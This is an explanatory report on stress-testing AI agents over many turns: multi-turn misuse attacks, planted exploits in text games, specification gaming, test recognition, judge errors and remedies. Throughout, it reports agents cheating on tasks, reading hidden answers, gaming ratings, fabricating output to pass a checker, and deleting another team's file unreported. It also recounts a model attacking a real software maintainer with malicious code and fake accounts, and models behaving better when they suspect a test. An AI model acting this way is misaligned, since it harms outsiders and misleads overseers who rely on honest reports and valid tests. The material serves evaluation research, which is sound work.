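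Even a good estimate applies to only one version of a model. Further training against an imperfect reward can make a rare exploit common within a few rounds, so developers need a new estimate for each version they plan to release. They may also need a new unsafe version to sample from, since one built for the old model may miss ways the new model fails.

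## Stress tests that run over many turns

Even a rare mistake becomes likely if a task takes long enough. If an agent has a constant 0.5% chance of failing at each turn, its chance of failing at least once in 100 turns is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. Testers who ask 100 separate questions have the same 39% chance of seeing a failure, so they will probably see none and may call the agent reliable.

Suppose a developer wants at most 1% of 100-turn tasks to contain a failure. The failure rate per turn then has to be about 0.01%, and by the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 single questions without a failure. Running 300 complete tasks without a failure gives the same bound and also takes 30,000 turns, but it doesn't require assuming, as the single questions do, that every turn of a long task is as safe as an opening question.

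The assumption often fails, because turns in the same task affect one another. For example, failures may cluster. If an agent averages one failure per 200 turns but fails ten times in every run that has any failures, only 5% of its 100-turn runs contain a failure.

Other failures depend on a history that no single question contains. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When agents then worked on a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. A test that gives every agent a fresh start would measure only the lower rate.

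### The parts of a test

In a typical many-turn test, a scenario sets the task and the surroundings. A tester, usually a language model, plays the user and adapts to what the target system does. The target may have simulated tools, which return invented results so that nothing happens in the real world. A judge then decides whether the target failed.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (Shouqi, Nazly et al., 2026) describes a simple multi-turn test without tools. The target plays a role, such as a healthcare assistant that must never diagnose anyone. Over ten exchanges, the tester moves from mild confusion to emotional pressure and false claims of authority, and the judge reads the conversation only after it has ended. Using several kinds of pressure instead of one lowered the targets' robustness scores by 0.17 to 0.20 on average, on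 a scale from 0 to 1.

Petri, an automated auditing tool, can also simulate a model's tools and surroundings. Researchers describe each scenario, and an auditor model runs it. This makes it practical to test hundreds of long tasks that would be dangerous or expensive to set up for real. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, used Petri to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that language models simulated the entire scenario, so none of Astra's commands reached a real system.

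An adaptive tester makes results harder to compare, because each target gets a different conversation. A difference between two scores may arise partly because the tester happened to use a better strategy on one target, so each scenario needs several runs.

### Counting attempts until the first failure

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, a test of how much help a user with harmful aims can get from an agent over several exchanges. STING measures misuse, not reward hacking, but its statistics can be used for any kind of failure.

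The scenarios come from AgentHarm, a set of 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. The tester tries up to ten plans for each of the resulting 176 prompts, with up to ten turns per plan. One judge model looks for refusals, and another checks whether the target has completed the current step. A plan succeeds once the target has completed every step, and the tester stops testing that prompt after the first success.

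Talokar and colleagues treat the number of plans until the first success as a survival time, much as medical researchers treat the time until a patient relapses. Because they count plans and not turns, a success on the second turn of a plan is equivalent to one on the ninth. If the target withstands all ten plans, the survival time is censored, meaning that it is known only to be longer than ten plans.

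The discovery function, Dis(s), gives the share of prompts for which a plan has succeeded by the s-th attempt. Adding up Dis(1) to Dis(10) gives one measure that also reflects how early the successes come. Suppose two agents each fail on 60% of prompts within ten plans. If the first agent's failures all come on the first plan and the second's all come on the tenth, their totals are 6 and 0.6. A simple success rate would rank them equal, although the first agent is far easier to break.

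Survival analysis also separates the effect of one factor from the difficulty of the prompts. The hazard is the chance that the next plan succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. Talokar and colleagues compared hazards within the same harmful task to estimate the effect of language. The hazard for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was 26% to 56% lower in Telugu than in English, while the hazard for Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 18% to 108% higher in Urdu than in English. In Telugu, Qwen3-Next often went along with the request but used its tools too clumsily to complete the plan, so the lower hazard doesn't show that it was more cautious.

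The table gives AgentHarm's own score, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100.

| Target | Single prompt | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

The comparison favours STING because its score is the best from up to ten plans, while the single prompt gets one try. But extra turns and tries don't guarantee a higher score. X-Teaming, a many-turn method designed for chatbots, scored lower than single prompts against all five targets, even with five plans. An agent can therefore look safe only because the test is weak.

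### Planting exploits that software can detect

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant exploits and use software to record every use of them, so no judge is needed. Their agents play text games with access to a simulated file system. In single-player games, it may contain a hidden file with the answer, or source code that reveals a bug in the game. In two-player games, one file reveals the opponent's instructions and another lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees.

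Roth and colleagues had agents play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games, to find out when hacking starts. They ran this 20 times for each of three models. Agents often played several games before first opening the answer file, and after that they almost always opened it again. A test that stopped after one game would have missed many of these hacks.

Agents may cheat again partly because they remember where they found the answer file. Vaid's result on new problems is better evidence that earlier cheating makes agents more willing to cheat, because the old solution no longer helped them directly.

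Most models hacked more as the games got harder. Telling agents in the prompt that they would be punished for losing, or that their existence depended on winning, made little difference, though it made the Claude and Gemini models hack less. Instructions to follow the rules reduced hacking, and an explicit ban reduced it further, but neither eliminated it.

Across all 21 games, with three games per run, 12 models hacked in an average of 8.5% to 28.5% of runs, depending on the model. Rates differed widely between exploits, as these five models show.

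| Model | Read the hidden answer | Exploited the bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Inserted text for the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |

A developer who tested GPT-5.4 only with hidden answers would have concluded that it doesn't hack. Even for that exploit, the 0% hacking rate comes from at most 65 runs, so the true rate could be nearly 5%.

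Planted exploits give clear-cut results, but they measure only the cheats the designers thought of. The rule for the hidden answer is also strict, because it counts any reading of the file as a hack, even if the agent was just looking around and didn't know what the file contained.

### Gaming that no single conversation reveals

Some gaming shows up only when testers compare many conversations. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a customer-service test among its eight settings. The agent works for a software company and must end each conversation by giving the customer a link to rate the agent's performance. Another language model plays the customer, who is either friendly and satisfied or belligerent and dissatisfied.

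An agent can game its ratings by withholding the link from angry customers. One missing link might be an oversight, so the researchers calculate a gaming rate: the share of hostile conversations without a link minus the share of friendly ones without it. If the agent leaves out the link in 30% of hostile conversations and 5% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 25%.

A difference could also have a cause other than gaming. The system ends every conversation after the agent's tenth message, and an argument with an angry customer may use up all ten before the agent says goodbye. The researchers also count negative differences as zero, which slightly inflates the gaming rate. With 100 conversations of each kind and a 10% chance of a missing link in both, random variation alone would give an average gaming rate of 1.7%.

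In another setting, an agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking script, saw that it checked only the answers' format, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed its task in most of the eight settings. Most of these models date from 2025, so their rates of gaming are a poor guide to current models. The more lasting result is that gaming increased after further reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The researchers compared four open models with versions that had gone through this training, and gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged by setting, it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others.

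We would expect this rise in cheating if models learn to exploit flawed checks during training, much of which uses coding problems. But the earlier versions also had more trouble with the complicated tasks and sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise comes from a greater tendency to cheat and how much from greater ability.

### Replaying a real incident

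A UK AISI test that went wrong in July 2026 let researchers study the role of history directly. Agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 by its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

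The proxy here was retrieving the data, but any sensible true reward would also have included leaving outsiders alone. During the exercise, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined whether this belief explained the attack.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary to fit within the model's context. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

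After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section that explicitly forbade the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Six of the seven models the researchers tested this way often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

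A test of direct questions would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of these models. Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of motivated reasoning. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

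The replays all started when the attack was about to happen, so they measure only whether a model abandons such a plan. To measure how often models form one, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run 100 new scenarios, with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Each scenario gave the target a cybersecurity exercise and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in their written reasoning when they didn't.

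| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
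| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models at 0%, GPT-5.5 is the less reassuring. It mostly cited obstacles like those that stopped some runs of Mythos 5, which couldn't open an email account or pass a test designed to keep out bots. Its rate might rise if an attack were easier or a later version more skilled.

### Current cheating rates

Gray Swan's tracker is the most recent comparison of ordinary agent tasks, with results ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. Faisal explains that the 25 scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

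Models from the same developer can differ greatly. Gray Swan lists 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both tested in November 2026. OpenAI's two newest models are much closer, at 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Even the lowest rate adds up over many tasks. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, if the runs are independent. The rate is also an average over scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same 0.8% rate, but a user whose work resembled that scenario would encounter cheating far more often than other users.

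### When the judge is wrong

A judge that is rarely wrong about a single turn can still misjudge many runs. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns, it will flag 39% of entirely harmless 100-turn runs. Researchers who report results per run therefore need to measure the judge's error rate per run too.

Talokar and colleagues had people check their two judges on individual exchanges. Of the refusals the first judge reported, 98% were real, and it detected 93% of those that occurred. For the second judge, which detects completed steps, the figures were 99% and 94%. These are good results, but a plan succeeds only if the judge detects every step. If its errors are independent, it would detect all the steps of a four-step plan at the first check only 78% of the time, though the tester can retry a step.

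Automatic scores can also agree with human ratings on average and still make systematic errors. The scores used by Shouqi and colleagues correlated at 0.82 with human ratings, but they rely partly on matching phrases. For the healthcare assistant, the phrase "you have" counts as a sign of a forbidden diagnosis, so a sensible reply such as "If you have chest pain, call an ambulance" would also match.

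A target's own explanations can mislead a judge too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. A judge with independent information about what is real is less likely to make this mistake than one that relies on the transcript.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely people examine the runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually audited 1,518 runs, covering 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the standard instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The average model passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found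 cheating in 0.3% of the logs of a cybersecurity benchmark. The first audit's 37.1% is a share of successful runs and NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs, but that alone can't explain a difference of this size.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it realises that its surroundings are artificial. It may attack people it concludes are simulated because it expects no real harm, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves unusually well, as it may when it concludes that someone is checking its alignment.

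Both problems affect the results from the 100 scenarios. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may not carry over to real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models each did so in fewer than 10%. However, Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated during the original incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has noticed that it is in one.

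The newer Claude models' low attack rates are hard to interpret because these models considered far more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have attacked less because they were better aligned, because they were better at recognising the test, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

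Recognising tests could greatly lower a model's measured failure rate. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests, never misbehaves in those, and has an overall failure rate of f. It then fails in f/(1 − a) of the tests it doesn't recognise. If f is 1% and the model recognises 90% of tests, it fails in 10% of the rest. If it recognises every test, we can't tell from the results how it behaves elsewhere.

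Testers can't measure a exactly, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few mentions of testing in their settings, but note that this gives only a lower bound, especially as most developers show outsiders little of their models' reasoning. They cite an Anthropic experiment that changed the model instead of the test. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to voice suspicion of a test, it misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

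Testers can also make scenarios more realistic. The replays of the July incident started from the summary of a real run, but GPT-6 Astra still detected the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left out its replay results.

### What reduces failures

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Researchers have also tried filters, and ways for agents to give up on an impossible task without failing.

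| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition of cheating with a list of banned methods and a threat of failure | Kouremetis | Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs |
| Explicit ban on hacking | Roth and colleagues | Less hacking in all five models, but not zero |
| Ban on the specific exploit | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Less gaming in every model but one, whose rate was already low |
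| Permission to skip an impossible task | Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | In the task with the empty file, gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for the others |
| Safety instructions | Talokar and colleagues | Score on harmful tasks fell by 37%, on harmless ones by 6% |
| Moderation filter on messages and replies | Talokar and colleagues | Score on harmful tasks fell by 10% |
| Filter for malicious prompts | Talokar and colleagues | Score on harmful tasks fell by 4% in English and less in other languages |

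Instructions helped in all these studies, but they are not dependable. In Kouremetis's experiment, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models cheated more when told not to. Banning specific exploits also requires developers to know them in advance, and they often don't.

Letting an agent skip a task works differently, because it removes part of the reason to cheat. An agent that has to submit something for every task can pass only by making up an answer, and permission to skip gives it an honest alternative. This helped less in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' programming tasks, where one test expected a wrong answer and the agent could pass only by producing it.

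The filter for malicious prompts probably had so little effect because it examines one message at a time, and STING divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Safety instructions reduced harmful behaviour more, but even with them, the many-turn test found more of it than single prompts did without them. With up to five plans, the instructions lowered Qwen3-Next's score in English from 67.8 to about 41, which is still above the 35.1 for single prompts without safety instructions.

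Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid's results suggest that developers should remove detected cheats from the record that other agents see, instead of just marking them as rejected.

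Limits on what an agent can do don't rely on its good behaviour. After the July incident, UK AISI tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, and its cyber tests no longer have internet access by default. This limits the harm a badly behaved agent can do during testing, but many agents need real access to be useful after release.

### Training on the test

Once developers train a model on a stress test, or choose between versions by their scores, the test becomes another proxy reward. A lower measured failure rate may then mean that the model behaves better, but the model may instead have learned to recognise the test or switched to cheats that the test doesn't detect, neither of which raises the true reward.

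Kouremetis saw this kind of switch happen without any training. Under stricter instructions, the remaining cheating moved from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the evaluation. A test that looked only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. However, outsiders can't check a private test's scenarios or judge for mistakes. Roth and colleagues have published their tests, as have Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. Other researchers can check and extend these tests, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident.

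Developers can detect some of the problem by keeping whole types of failure out of training, as SpecBench holds back tests that combine features. They might train a model not to use three of Roth and colleagues' four exploits and test it on the fourth. A model that had learned to play fairly should improve on the fourth as well, but one that had only learned to avoid certain files would not. A model's use of one exploit reveals little about its use of another, so developers have no reason to assume that the improvement will carry over. If they keep adjusting the training until the model also passes on the fourth exploit, they need a fifth to test it on.
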